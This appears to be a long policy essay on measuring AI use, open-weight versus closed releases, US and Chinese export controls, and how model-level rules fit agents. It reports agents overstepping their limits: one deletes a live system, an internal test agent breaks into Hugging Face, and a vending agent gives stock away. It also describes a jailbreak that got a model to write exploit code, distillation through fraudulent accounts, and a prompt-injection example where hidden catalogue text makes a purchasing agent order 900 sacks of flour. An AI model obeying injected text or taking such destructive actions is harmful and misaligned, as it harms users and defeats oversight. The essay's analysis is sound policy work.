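Manufacturers and market analysts count devices shipped. Shipment figures include phones whose owners never use the AI, and they don't measure how often other owners use it. If a device calls a hosted model, that use is counted in the host's tokens, mixed in with all other use. Mozilla's report mentions farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis, without a signal, from a model small enough to run on the phone. This use is probably valuable, but it isn't included in any token count.

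No comparable public figure exists for internal use. The leading laboratories don't regularly publish how many tokens their own staff and unreleased models consume, or how many agents they run. The summaries that developers send to California cover risks, so even the state may not learn how much AI they use internally.

### How the ranking changes

The figures from May to September 2026 are close enough in date to compare ordinary use with agent use, and closed models with open-weight ones.

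| Measure | Source and month | Larger | Smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | OpenAI, September | ChatGPT: over 1.2 billion | ChatGPT Work and Codex: over 35 million |
| Requests | Vercel, May | Without a final tool call: just over three quarters | With one: just under a quarter |
| Tokens | Vercel, May | With a final tool call: well over half | Without one: the rest |
| Tokens | Vercel, August | Open-weight models: 56% | Closed models: 44% |
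| Estimated spending | Vercel, August | Closed models: 86% | Open-weight models: 14% |

How widely a type of AI appears to be used depends on whether one counts users, tokens or spending. OpenAI's agents have about 3% as many users as ChatGPT, yet agents take most of the tokens on Vercel. Open-weight models lead closed ones by tokens but trail far behind by spending. In June, open-weight models had 29% of Vercel's tokens and under 4% of its spending, while about one in eight of its enterprise customers used one, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*. People can therefore use accurate figures to argue either for rules on agents, by citing tokens, or against them, by citing users.

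These shares also can't be added up to 100%, because the categories overlap. An agent that runs on a hosted copy of a DeepSeek model, for example, belongs in three of them. The figures do support the conclusion that newer forms of deployment have joined the older ones rather than replaced them. Chatbot audiences, open-weight tokens and the share of tokens that goes to agents have all grown over the past year.

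### Why volume is the wrong weight for rare, severe harm

Volume of use is a sensible guide to frequent, modest harms, such as bad medical advice or petty fraud, because twice as many users will mean roughly twice as many victims. But the frontier laws are mostly about catastrophes, and the risk of those doesn't scale with volume in the same way.

Suppose hosted Heron answers a billion requests a week and one in ten million causes a $100 loss. That makes 100 losses, or $10,000, a week. A second deployment of Heron handles only a thousand requests a week, but each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 billion of damage. Its expected loss is $100 million a week, which is ten thousand times as much from a millionth of the requests.

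Counting past accidents wouldn't correct the mistake, because the second deployment has about a 59% chance of having no accidents in a year. If it had none, it would look like the safer of the two during that year.

The amount of use still matters, because more uses that could go badly wrong mean more danger. But none of the published measures separates those uses from the rest, so an assessor has to judge each form of deployment by other means.

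Severity is how much damage a single use could do. It depends on the model's abilities and what the model is connected to. An agent that reads a calendar is less dangerous than the same agent with control of a power station. Severity is somewhat lower for open-weight models as long as they trail the best closed ones. Mozilla estimates that gap at about four months.

How easily a deployment or its effects can be reversed also matters. A host can withdraw a faulty update within hours, which a developer can't do once it has published a model's weights. Nobody can undo an injury caused by a machine, though a bank can sometimes recover a payment that an agent made by mistake.

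Finally, deployments differ in whether anyone can intervene, which requires both the power to stop the system and a chance to notice the problem in time. A customer of an agent platform may have a stop button but be asleep when the agent deletes files. When a developer uses its own system internally, the developer can stop it, but nobody outside can step in if the developer fails to notice a problem or chooses to continue.

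Judged this way, private copies of open weights and internal use rank much higher than they would by any measure of volume, and ordinary chat on a hosted service ranks lower. Outsiders also measure these two higher-ranked forms worst, and for the same reason. Most usage data come from hosts, and a host that can count use can usually stop it too. A regulator who relies on these data will tend to concentrate on deployments that someone already controls.

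These judgements are much more subjective than a token count. Two careful people could disagree by a factor of a thousand about the chance of a catastrophe, and an official could justify almost any priority by picking a frightening number. Assessors can limit this by publishing their assumptions and checking how wrong those assumptions would have to be to change the ranking. In the Heron example, if the chance of disaster were a thousand times lower than supposed, the small deployment would still have ten times the expected loss of the large one. If it were a hundred thousand times lower, the large deployment would have the greater expected loss, and the regulator would have done better to prioritise by volume.

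## Does control over weights release still matter?

Nobody can monitor or recall a private copy of a model, so anyone who wants to control it has to act before the developer publishes the weights. Governments, companies and campaigners have therefore argued about publication since 2019. Critics now consider this debate outdated, because most measurable AI use goes through a host and one of the worst incidents of 2026 involved unpublished models. But other events that year complicate their view. In June the US government took two hosted models offline with a single letter, but under the same law it could do almost nothing about a very capable open-weight model that a Chinese company released in July.

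### From GPT-2 to Kimi K3

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but held back the full version for fear of misuse. It released progressively larger versions over the following months, the last in November. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers only, and about a week later someone posted them publicly online. The US Commerce Department asked for public comment on open weights in February 2024. Withers (2024), writing for the defence think tank CNAS, replied in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* that rising costs and secrecy might widen the gap between open and closed models. The department's report that summer advised against restrictions for the time being. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* counted California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed that September, among the proposals to limit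 the distribution of open models.

The dispute intensified again on 16 July 2026, when the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), and *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules* (Govrin) calls it the largest open-weight model ever released. Six days later the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. According to *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026), the allegation was that Moonshot had queried Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale, through a platform designed to avoid detection, and had used export-controlled Nvidia servers by way of Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions within hours.

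Moonshot had little time to distil Fable 5 before K3's launch. Anthropic released the model on 9 June and had to withdraw it from 12 June to 1 July, so customers could use it on only about 18 of the 37 days before the launch. If Moonshot did distil Fable 5, it probably did so late in K3's training.

Twenty-five companies and organisations published an open letter on 24 July opposing restrictions on open models (Nvidia, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). They conceded that open weights carry real risks but argued that prohibition was the wrong response. More than 230 organisations eventually signed, many of which profit from free models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that Nvidia has also invested about $800 million in another signatory, the open-weight developer Reflection AI. Anthropic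 has the opposite interest, since it sells access to closed models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied critics' accusations that it wanted a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and supported mandatory testing for sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

The threatened sanctions hadn't followed by mid-October. In September, lawmakers advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging Congress to preserve access to open-weight models, partly because they lower costs (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026). So by the end of 2026 the American debate was mostly about how to compete with Chinese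 open models, and much less about whether anyone should publish weights at all.

The best open-weight models are now perhaps four to six months behind the best closed models on sale. Mozilla estimated four months, and in July observers whom Stout quotes rated K3 about level with the best public models of early 2026. The gap depends on the task. K3 beat Fable 5 on one leaderboard for building web pages, according to Govrin. The leading closed developers also have stronger models that they haven't released, and open-weight models are further behind those.

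### What a developer gives up by publishing

Publishing Fable 5's weights would remove protections that Anthropic has described in detail. Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each conversation and redirect requests that look like preparation for a cyberattack to a weaker model. Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days to look for patterns of misuse.

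If Anthropic published Fable 5's weights, the only safeguard that would go with them is the model's trained refusals. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that people can get around those by fine-tuning the model or by jailbreaking it, which means prompting it in ways that defeat its safeguards. The classifiers are separate programs, so anyone running the weights could leave them out. Anthropic would not receive any conversations, so it could not look for patterns in them. It also could not repair copies that people had already downloaded. When researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier in about two weeks and applied it to every user at once. With published weights, it could only post a better version and hope that people switched.

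Customers value open weights for much the same reasons that security officials worry about them. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't have to send patient records to anyone, and no company or government can switch the model off. When Fable 5's customers lost access to it within hours in June, such a hospital could have kept using its own model.

Size limits this independence. Even if each of K3's 2.8 trillion parameters takes up only half a byte, the weights fill 1.4 terabytes. Holding them in memory takes 18 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes each, and running the model takes additional memory. A company, a university or a well-funded criminal group can buy or rent that much hardware, but hardly anyone has it at home, so most K3 users will go through a host. The limit is temporary for any given level of ability, because smaller models keep catching up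 with older large ones.

### The case that the fight is outdated

Stout works at the International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank that generally prefers markets to regulation. He argues that the gap between free and paid models is narrowing. If a free model can match the best paid ones after a few quarters, parts of what AI developers sell are becoming a commodity, and profits will move to data, distribution and applications. Linux, for example, copied many functions of Windows and later became the basis of Android and much of the cloud business. Stout concludes that governments should "police the API", or programming interface, because the company that runs it can detect and stop abuse most cheaply. That company can see who opens accounts, how they pay and the pattern of their requests.

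Stout's main opponent is Dean Ball, who co-wrote the paper on entity-based regulation and is now head of strategic futures at OpenAI. Ball calls open weights "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in better models. OpenAI sells access to closed models, so it would gain if governments agreed. Stout replies that free substitutes pose little threat as long as customers keep paying for frontier models, and closed models' large share of spending suggests that customers still do.

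However, whether models are a commodity has little to do with whether they are dangerous. Ammonium nitrate fertiliser is a commodity, and many governments restrict its sale because people have made bombs from it. A cheap product with many suppliers is usually harder to control than an expensive one with only three. Stout's economic argument weakens the commercial case against open weights but not the security case.

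His argument about access is much better, especially on distillation. Anthropic has said that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, collected more than 16 million exchanges with its models through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They all went through an interface that Anthropic controlled. In October it reported new defences, including limits on editing a conversation's history and a system for detecting bulk extraction. According to CTB with Zhou Zhou, Anthropic said these had cut extractable reasoning by 90 to 99 percent, but warned that extraction would move to less protected providers.

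Distillation also links hosted models and open weights more closely than the debate assumes. If a hosted model is badly guarded, its abilities may appear a few months later in weights that anyone can download. Restricting access to hosted models therefore helps control what others can release, which gives people who worry about open weights good reason to support it.

The argument stops working when nobody provides access. Stout's proposal covers someone who uses K3 through a host, provided that the rule binds the host as well as the developer, but not someone who runs K3 on private machines. *Model Panic*, a defence of open models from the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only who can use it easily. If a downloadable model can already do the same thing, restricting one host mostly inconveniences its customers,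 but if no open model comes close, the restriction does keep the capability out of reach for a few months.

### What agents change

Agents give supporters of release controls a better argument than they had in 2019. GPT-2 could write a misleading article, but a person had to post it. An agent can search a network for weaknesses, write code to exploit one and run the code. If the agent uses hosted Heron, a host and usually a platform can cut it off. If someone downloads Heron's weights and a free scaffold and runs both on private machines, only that person can stop the agent.

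At the end of 2025, nearly all of the 30 well-known agents that Staufer and colleagues documented relied on closed models. Open-weight developers are now aiming at the agent market too. Govrin reports that K3 beat two leading closed models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on a set of coding and agent benchmarks at about 40% lower cost. Reflection AI's first open-weight model, Beam, released in October, is also for programming and agents.

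Such an agent has no intermediary between the user and the model, but it still needs an internet connection, and often a rented server, an email account or a way to pay. The companies that supply these can refuse service. *You Can't Export Control the Future*, from Stout's think tank, ICLE, favours controls of this kind, at cloud services and identity systems. These controls work equally well on open and closed models, but the companies applying them see much less than a model's host does. A cloud company can tell that a customer has rented 18 processors, but usually not that the model on them is writing an exploit.

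Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing system Drupal and co-founded the software company Acquia, would rely more on whoever builds the agent. He points out in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that a model can write a command to delete a database, but the agent's permissions determine whether the command runs. Rules about permissions, logs and human approval would prevent many accidents, whatever model the agent uses. But they do little against attackers, who build their own agents and can grant them every permission.

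Defenders also benefit from having no host. The signatories of the July letter argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models, and the experience with Fable 5 supports them. Anthropic's new classifier blocks more harmless requests than the old one did, and CyberScoop expects this to make the model harder to use for defensive work. A security team investigating a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during an internal test, has to examine malicious code, which a classifier may mistake for an attack. If the team runs an open-weight model on its own machines, no provider can lock it out during an emergency, and it doesn't have to send evidence of the break-in to another company. Stout adds that free models might protect billions of devices, which a $200-a-month subscription can't.

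Nobody has measured well how the benefits to defenders compare with the benefits to attackers. An organisation can take months to install security fixes, and an attacker needs only one machine without them. But a defender can use the same model to check a whole codebase before releasing it. The balance could therefore differ between a large software company and a small town's water supplier.

Buytaert proposes that a government might block publication in rare cases, if there is clear evidence both that release would make catastrophic harm much easier than it already is with existing tools and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. By July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, but he thought one eventually would. The second condition is harder for one country to meet. If the US government blocked an American model when Moonshot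 was about to publish an equally capable one, it would gain a few weeks, but it would gain much more time by blocking a model six months ahead of every other open one.

A government has to do less to require testing than to block a release. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban a terrible idea but argues that developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks before release. Open models would not be exempt from duties that apply to closed ones. This is close to Amodei's position, and it makes developers act before release, while they still can.

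### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations for defensive security work. A week earlier, the president had signed an executive order setting up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government on new models.

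Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify some software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The finding reached senior officials. Accounts differ about what happened next. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that Anthropic refused. He compared the result of the jailbreak to a working cyberweapon. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the jailbreak as a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

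On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could access either model, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. By its own account, it was recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Its other models stayed available.

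An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained its new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and had promised the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing.

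Anthropic also repeated the Amazon researchers' work on other models. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, an older open-weight model, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. But Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and had seen the Amazon report, also thought the response was out of proportion to it. If the tests are right, the government spent almost three weeks keeping hundreds of millions of people from doing something they could already do with a freely downloadable model.

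That comparison doesn't quite settle whether the order was reasonable. Officials might have feared that someone who had found one way past the safeguards would soon find another, and reach abilities that only Mythos 5 was supposed to offer. Nobody had found a general way past the safeguards by the end of June, but Anthropic expects that someone eventually will.

### Why the same law barely touches a published file

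Commerce acted under export control law, which covers goods and information that leave the country or reach foreigners. It isn't obvious that either happens when someone in Toronto types a question to Fable 5, since the weights stay on the server and the user receives only an answer. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

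The letter cited two provisions, one allowing interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security and the other requiring a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Yet the order also applied to Canadians. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the order's breadth unprecedented.

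The department could argue that access amounts to an export because a foreign laboratory can distil the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing the model to ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's human-readable source code can count as an export, but giving them the compiled version does not, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make a chatbot's answer an export.

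Weights themselves are a much easier case for export law. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's national security division, calls them the cleanest fit because they are the technology itself. He adds that a control on hosted weights would mostly affect a developer's foreign employees, since nobody else has access to them. Some of those employees might be the people best able to repair the safeguards.

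American export regulations stop applying to model weights once the developer publishes them. Under BIS's *§ 734.7 Published*, software that anyone may obtain and pass on is no longer subject to the regulations. SLAC's *Publicly Available*, a summary by a national laboratory in California, confirms that posting on a public website counts as publishing. The regulations therefore apply most clearly to unpublished weights that stay on a server and cross no border.

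Officials have mostly accepted that they can't control weights after publication. In January 2025 the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of certain closed models but not on published weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes. The Trump administration declined to enforce even those controls. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos but Major Questions Remain* gives a practical reason for excluding published weights, which is that nobody can contain their distribution.

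Commerce could still narrow the exclusion. The same regulation makes an exception for files that let people print gun parts at home, which remain controlled even after someone posts them online. Commerce could write a similar exception for dangerous weights, or send an American developer a letter before the developer publishes. Either step would face a constitutional challenge, because it is unclear whether weights are speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections from the start.

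None of this would bind Moonshot. The government could put the company on the Entity List, which restricts what Americans may supply to it, but Americans could still download K3. Sanctions law exempts informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok. Bills on government purchasing avoid the problem by binding the user instead. The China FIREWALL Act, which two representatives introduced on 1 October, would forbid federal agencies to use Chinese models or software built on them, and a section of the Senate's defence bill would extend a similar ban to models derived from Chinese ones. Agencies can comply with such bans whether a model is hosted or downloaded, but the bans do nothing about misuse by anyone else.

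### Beijing's opposite approach

On 16 October, China proposed nearly the reverse of the June order. Its commerce ministry's draft would require a licence to export the technology of the most powerful models, including by installing them on computers abroad, but would not restrict access through programming interfaces, apps and websites. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), this could let companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while Beijing watches more closely what technology leaves the country.

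The ministry's draft covers models that used at least 10^26 training operations, have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten on public evaluations, according to Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which is based on the ministry's text. The draft exempts models that are already public, including K3, but a successor to K3 of the same size would need a licence. The ministry lists new open releases among the cases for automatic licensing. Companies already have to register before they export a listed technology, and the developer MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered for the open release of some of its models.

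An automatic licence is a light burden, but the Chinese government could later use the licensing requirement to stop a release. Since the leading open-weight models are Chinese, this draft may have more influence than any American bill on which weights the world can download. The consultation closed on 15 November.

| Measure | Remote access to a hosted model | Publishing new weights | Weights already public |
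|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce's order, June 2026 | Licence for foreigners, two named models | Licence, same two models | Outside |
| US export rules as usually applied | Outside | Unrestricted | Outside |
| China's draft, October 2026 | Outside | Licence for the most powerful models, probably automatic | Outside |
| China FIREWALL Act (bill) | Federal agencies may not use Chinese models | No restriction | Federal agencies may not use Chinese models |

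Control over release still matters because neither government's export rules apply to weights that are already public (see the last column of the table). A government that wants to use export law therefore has to act before publication.

### Release to a chosen few

The long debate over open and closed models paid little attention to a third option, making a model available only to organisations the developer selects. Mythos 5 went to the members of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic lets chosen partners use its most capable models to find and repair flaws in their software. The day Lutnick exempted some of these partners, another developer announced that it was releasing its new models first to "a small group of trusted partners" whose names it had shared with the government.

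Restricted release has precedents in GPT-2 and LLaMA, but the method has changed. Meta sent researchers the LLaMA weights, and one leak defeated the restriction. Anthropic suspended and later restored its partners' access to Mythos 5, so the partners evidently use the model on computers that Anthropic controls.

The government gave more weight to who would use the model than to the safeguards on it. On 26 June it allowed Mythos 5 back into use, but only by a few American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards, stayed offline for everyone. The two products share the same model, so a rule based only on the model couldn't treat them differently.

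Under California's definition, a release of this kind counts as deployment because the partners are third parties, so the developer must publish its report. But the law doesn't regulate who gets access. Anthropic picked its partners, and in June the government approved some of them and made others wait. Neither the company nor the government had to publish its criteria or hear appeals from organisations that were left out.

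Restricted release is meant to give defenders a head start, which lasts until an open-weight model catches up. If open-weight models generally trail by four to six months, the partners would get about that long, though the gap in hacking ability may be wider or narrower. A water company that isn't a partner benefits only if its software suppliers are partners and it installs their fixes before the head start ends.

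## Model-level rules applied to agents and agent platforms

The EU's rules for general-purpose models and the American frontier laws both rely heavily on developers to assess what their models can do. An assessment is useful only if it predicts what people will later do with the model. Prediction is fairly easy for a chatbot, because the developer tests more or less what it sells. It is harder for an agent, because another company usually adds tools, memory and instructions after the test, and a customer then grants it permissions.

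### One model in several scaffolds

Researchers can measure how much the added software matters by keeping a model fixed and changing only its scaffold. Starace (2026) did this in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, using questions that require several steps and tools. The accuracy of Anthropic's Opus on the harder questions differed by up to 28 percentage points between scaffolds. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold, but on the harder questions, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from a more structured one.

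Programming tests show similar effects. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), xAI's model Grok 4 fixed 14 to 16 percentage points more of the software bugs in a standard test when it ran in xAI's own scaffold instead of a public one. But the same paper also lists an agent whose success rate rose from 80% to 100% after its builders cut its tools from 15 to 2. So a developer can't find the upper limit of a model's abilities just by testing it in the most elaborate scaffold available.

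Scaffolds can also change how a model works without changing its score much. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes tests in which agents had to reproduce the results of scientific papers. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 took its answer from a picture of a graph in 3% of runs with one scaffold and 31% with another. Two agents with similar scores may therefore fail in different ways, which matters to a tester looking for dangerous failures.

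The size of the problem depends on the task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how consistently models ranked across different scaffolds, with 1 meaning perfect consistency. The score was 0.85 for reproducing scientific work but only 0.15 for tasks on live websites, although the second figure is very uncertain. DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) that its model's performance held up well across several scaffolds on two programming tests. DeepSeek's customers use many different scaffolds, so the company had a commercial reason to train for this and to publish the result.

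Some of what a scaffold adds may eventually become part of the model. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes experiments in which models were trained to do alone what a teacher model did with a scaffold. Models the same size as the teacher still performed worse than the teacher with its scaffold, but larger models narrowed or closed the gap. An unusually good agent may therefore show regulators early what the next base model will do without a scaffold.

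### Three sources of gain

Goemans and colleagues explain why these results are a problem for model-level governance, which they say works only if developers can find and reduce dangerous abilities before release. They divide current non-model gains into three kinds.

Inference gain comes from using more compute while the model runs. A user can let the model think for longer, or run many attempts and combine them. Goemans and colleagues cite a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that matched larger reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3-mini, by repeatedly combining its own answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the stronger model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

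The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found larger effects. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the longest hacking tasks that models can complete with at least an 80% chance of success, measuring length by the time a skilled person needs. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models managed tasks of roughly two hours. With 50 million they managed about 14 hours, so twenty times as many tokens allowed tasks about seven times as long. AISI also tested models on a simulated network that would take a human expert around 20 hours to break into, and no model completed the break-in with fewer than 30 million tokens.

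Inference gain, the improvement that comes from running a model for longer, makes training compute a less reliable measure of ability. Within limits, it lets a smaller model below a legal threshold match a larger one above it. It also lets open-weight models catch up with closed ones, whose developers have more ways to prevent misuse.

Large token budgets also make tests expensive. Suppose tokens cost $5 per million. An attacker can try one valuable target with 50 million tokens for $250. Running 200 tasks ten times each, with the same budget for every run, costs a tester $500,000. If the tester uses a smaller budget to save money, the model will look safer than it is. AISI found that newer models benefit more from extra computing, so this error may be growing. It doesn't occur on every task, however. On a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget, probably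 because an agent can't check medical advice the way it can check whether its code runs.

Systems gain comes from what people build around the model, including tools, prompts and teams of agents. Goemans and colleagues think most of these additions don't create new dangers, but they give examples of some that do. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger. In 2024 it became the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown software vulnerability. Several groups outside the big developers have since built systems for the same purpose. In autumn 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex attack system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

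This kind of gain weakens the assumption that a developer can discover before release what skilled users will be able to do with its model. The developer has a few months and a limited staff to test the model, while thousands of outsiders keep experimenting for as long as it is available. A scaffold also costs little compared with a training run, and anyone can copy a good design once it is published.

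Asset gain comes from giving a model something its testers didn't have, such as classified data, a list of undisclosed software flaws or military hardware. Goemans and colleagues have less evidence here because the assets are secret. They cite earlier research in which specialised data improved a model as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have, but that research doesn't show that governments hold such data. The assumption that testers and users have the same materials fails only for the few organisations that own these assets, so joint testing with national security agencies would be a more natural remedy than a duty on every developer.

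Goemans and colleagues expect further gains from robots, from models that keep learning after release, and from large numbers of agents interacting.

### Whether the base model still sets the limit

Goemans and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a scaffold can only bring out what the model makes possible, and they concede that Big Sleep and other famous examples used models at or near the frontier.

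There is good evidence for the objection. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores from programming tests. When researchers kept one scaffold and replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude Opus 4, the success rate rose from 49.0% to 73.2%. Changing the scaffold around Opus 4 and the later Opus 4.5 made much less difference, with scores between 73.2% and 77.6%. Scores for the older GPT-4o varied more across scaffolds, from 23.2% to 38.8%. On these tests, scaffolds mattered less as models improved, as Starace expected but didn't find on the harder GAIA questions. Part of the difference may be that scores near the top of a test have less room to vary.

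Goemans and colleagues reply that even if the most capable systems always need a frontier model, more people can achieve dangerous results as widely available systems improve. This is true, but it changes the argument. The original claim was that testing a model doesn't reveal what people can do with it, while the reply is about the growing number of people who can do what once required the best model. Much of that growth comes from better small and open-weight models, which rules on models and their release are well suited to address.

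The objection therefore shows that model-level rules aren't obsolete, as Goemans and colleagues agree, but it doesn't show that a single test before release is enough. Even if a model sets the upper limit on an agent's abilities, its developer may not find that limit when testing with a small budget and the wrong scaffold. Retesting old models when someone finds a better method would help, and would still be a model-level measure.

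Another objection is that the alternatives aren't ready. Rules for whole companies may turn into paperwork. Rules for everyone who builds on a model have to cover a huge number of firms, most of them harmless. Cloud companies could watch for suspicious patterns in computing, but this raises privacy problems, and heavy use may be too common to stand out. Goemans and colleagues accept nearly all of this and argue only that governments should prepare before model-level rules have visibly failed. That is a fair case for research and trials, but a weak one for new laws now. The objection is much stronger against cloud monitoring than against agent controls, which companies already sell.

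Nine of the eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if legal duties moved from model developers to others. But they propose only a limited shift, since they want developers to keep testing their models and to monitor them for longer.

### How the AI Act treats agents

The AI Act is the largest test of how a law written before agents became common applies to them. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that the Act covers agents in principle but suits them badly. The paper criticizes what the Act regulates, how it divides responsibility and when it gives regulators information.

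The Act's duties apply to models and systems, which Gardhouse and colleagues call artifacts. An agent's danger depends a great deal on its permissions, which aren't part of the artifact. If a company gives its scheduling agent access to the corporate bank account, the agent becomes far more dangerous, but its purpose may stay the same. In that case, the new access wouldn't trigger the Act's heaviest duties for systems, because those depend on purpose.

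The Commission has partly addressed this problem. Under its draft guidelines of May 2026, a general-purpose agent counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in the instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer isn't enough if the same documents make those uses look feasible.

The criticism is also weaker for the most capable models. Their developers can follow a voluntary code of practice, which 24 companies have signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Under the code, developers should evaluate models with tools and scaffolds, allow a safety margin for later improvements and keep monitoring after release. This addresses part of Goemans and colleagues' concern. But developers can mostly choose the methods they consider appropriate, and AISI's figures show that even an ordinary choice, such as the token budget, can greatly affect evaluation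 results.

Another difficulty is that the Act divides responsibility among the provider of the model, the provider of the system built on it, and the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system. Each relies on information from the one before, and, as with HubSpot's agents, none has a complete view. The law is strictest for high-risk systems, which providers must design so that a person can supervise and stop them. Even there, Gardhouse and colleagues find no clear duty on the deployer to put those measures in place. Companies that make tools for agents usually fall outside all three roles.

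Regulators get most of their information before a product goes on sale, and after that mainly from periodic and serious-accident reports, but an agent may have new tools by the following week. The EU AI Act also assumes that a person can press a stop button and bring the system to a safe state. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) describes how Amazon's programming agent Kiro deleted a live system in December 2025 and caused a 13-hour regional outage of Amazon's cloud. Stopping the agent after the deletion would not have restored the system.

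These critics tend to overlook the drawbacks of closer monitoring. A regulator that continuously monitored agents would see a good deal of confidential business information and people's private lives, and would need many more staff to make sense of what it saw. The EU's AI Office had about 125 employees for all its work in late 2025. METR, a private organisation that focuses on the risks of agents built on advanced models, had 30.

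### Who answers for 900 sacks of flour

Suppose Tilia, a six-person firm in the EU, builds a purchasing agent on hosted Heron. The agent runs on another company's platform, which holds customers' payment cards, and uses a third company's tool to search suppliers' catalogues. A bakery's owner asks the agent for 20 sacks of flour, which should cost €400. One catalogue page contains hidden text that instructs any AI reading it to order 900 sacks. The tool passes the text to Heron, which follows it, and the platform pays €18,000. The seller refuses to take the flour back.

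Both halves of this story have happened separately. Gardhouse and Oueslati describe a web page whose hidden instructions made an agent send its user's login details to an attacker. Agents have also traded badly without being attacked. Claude sold metal cubes below cost when Anthropic let it run an office vending machine. Gardhouse and colleagues report that an improved version then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

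Heron's developer has to document the model and give Tilia the information it needs to comply with the Act. If Heron is in the upper tier, the developer must also look for systemic risks, including those that arise when others use Heron in agents. But a systemic risk must have significant effects on the whole EU market or on society, and a problem with one bakery's flour is too small to count. The developer may have met every duty even if Heron is unusually easy to trick.

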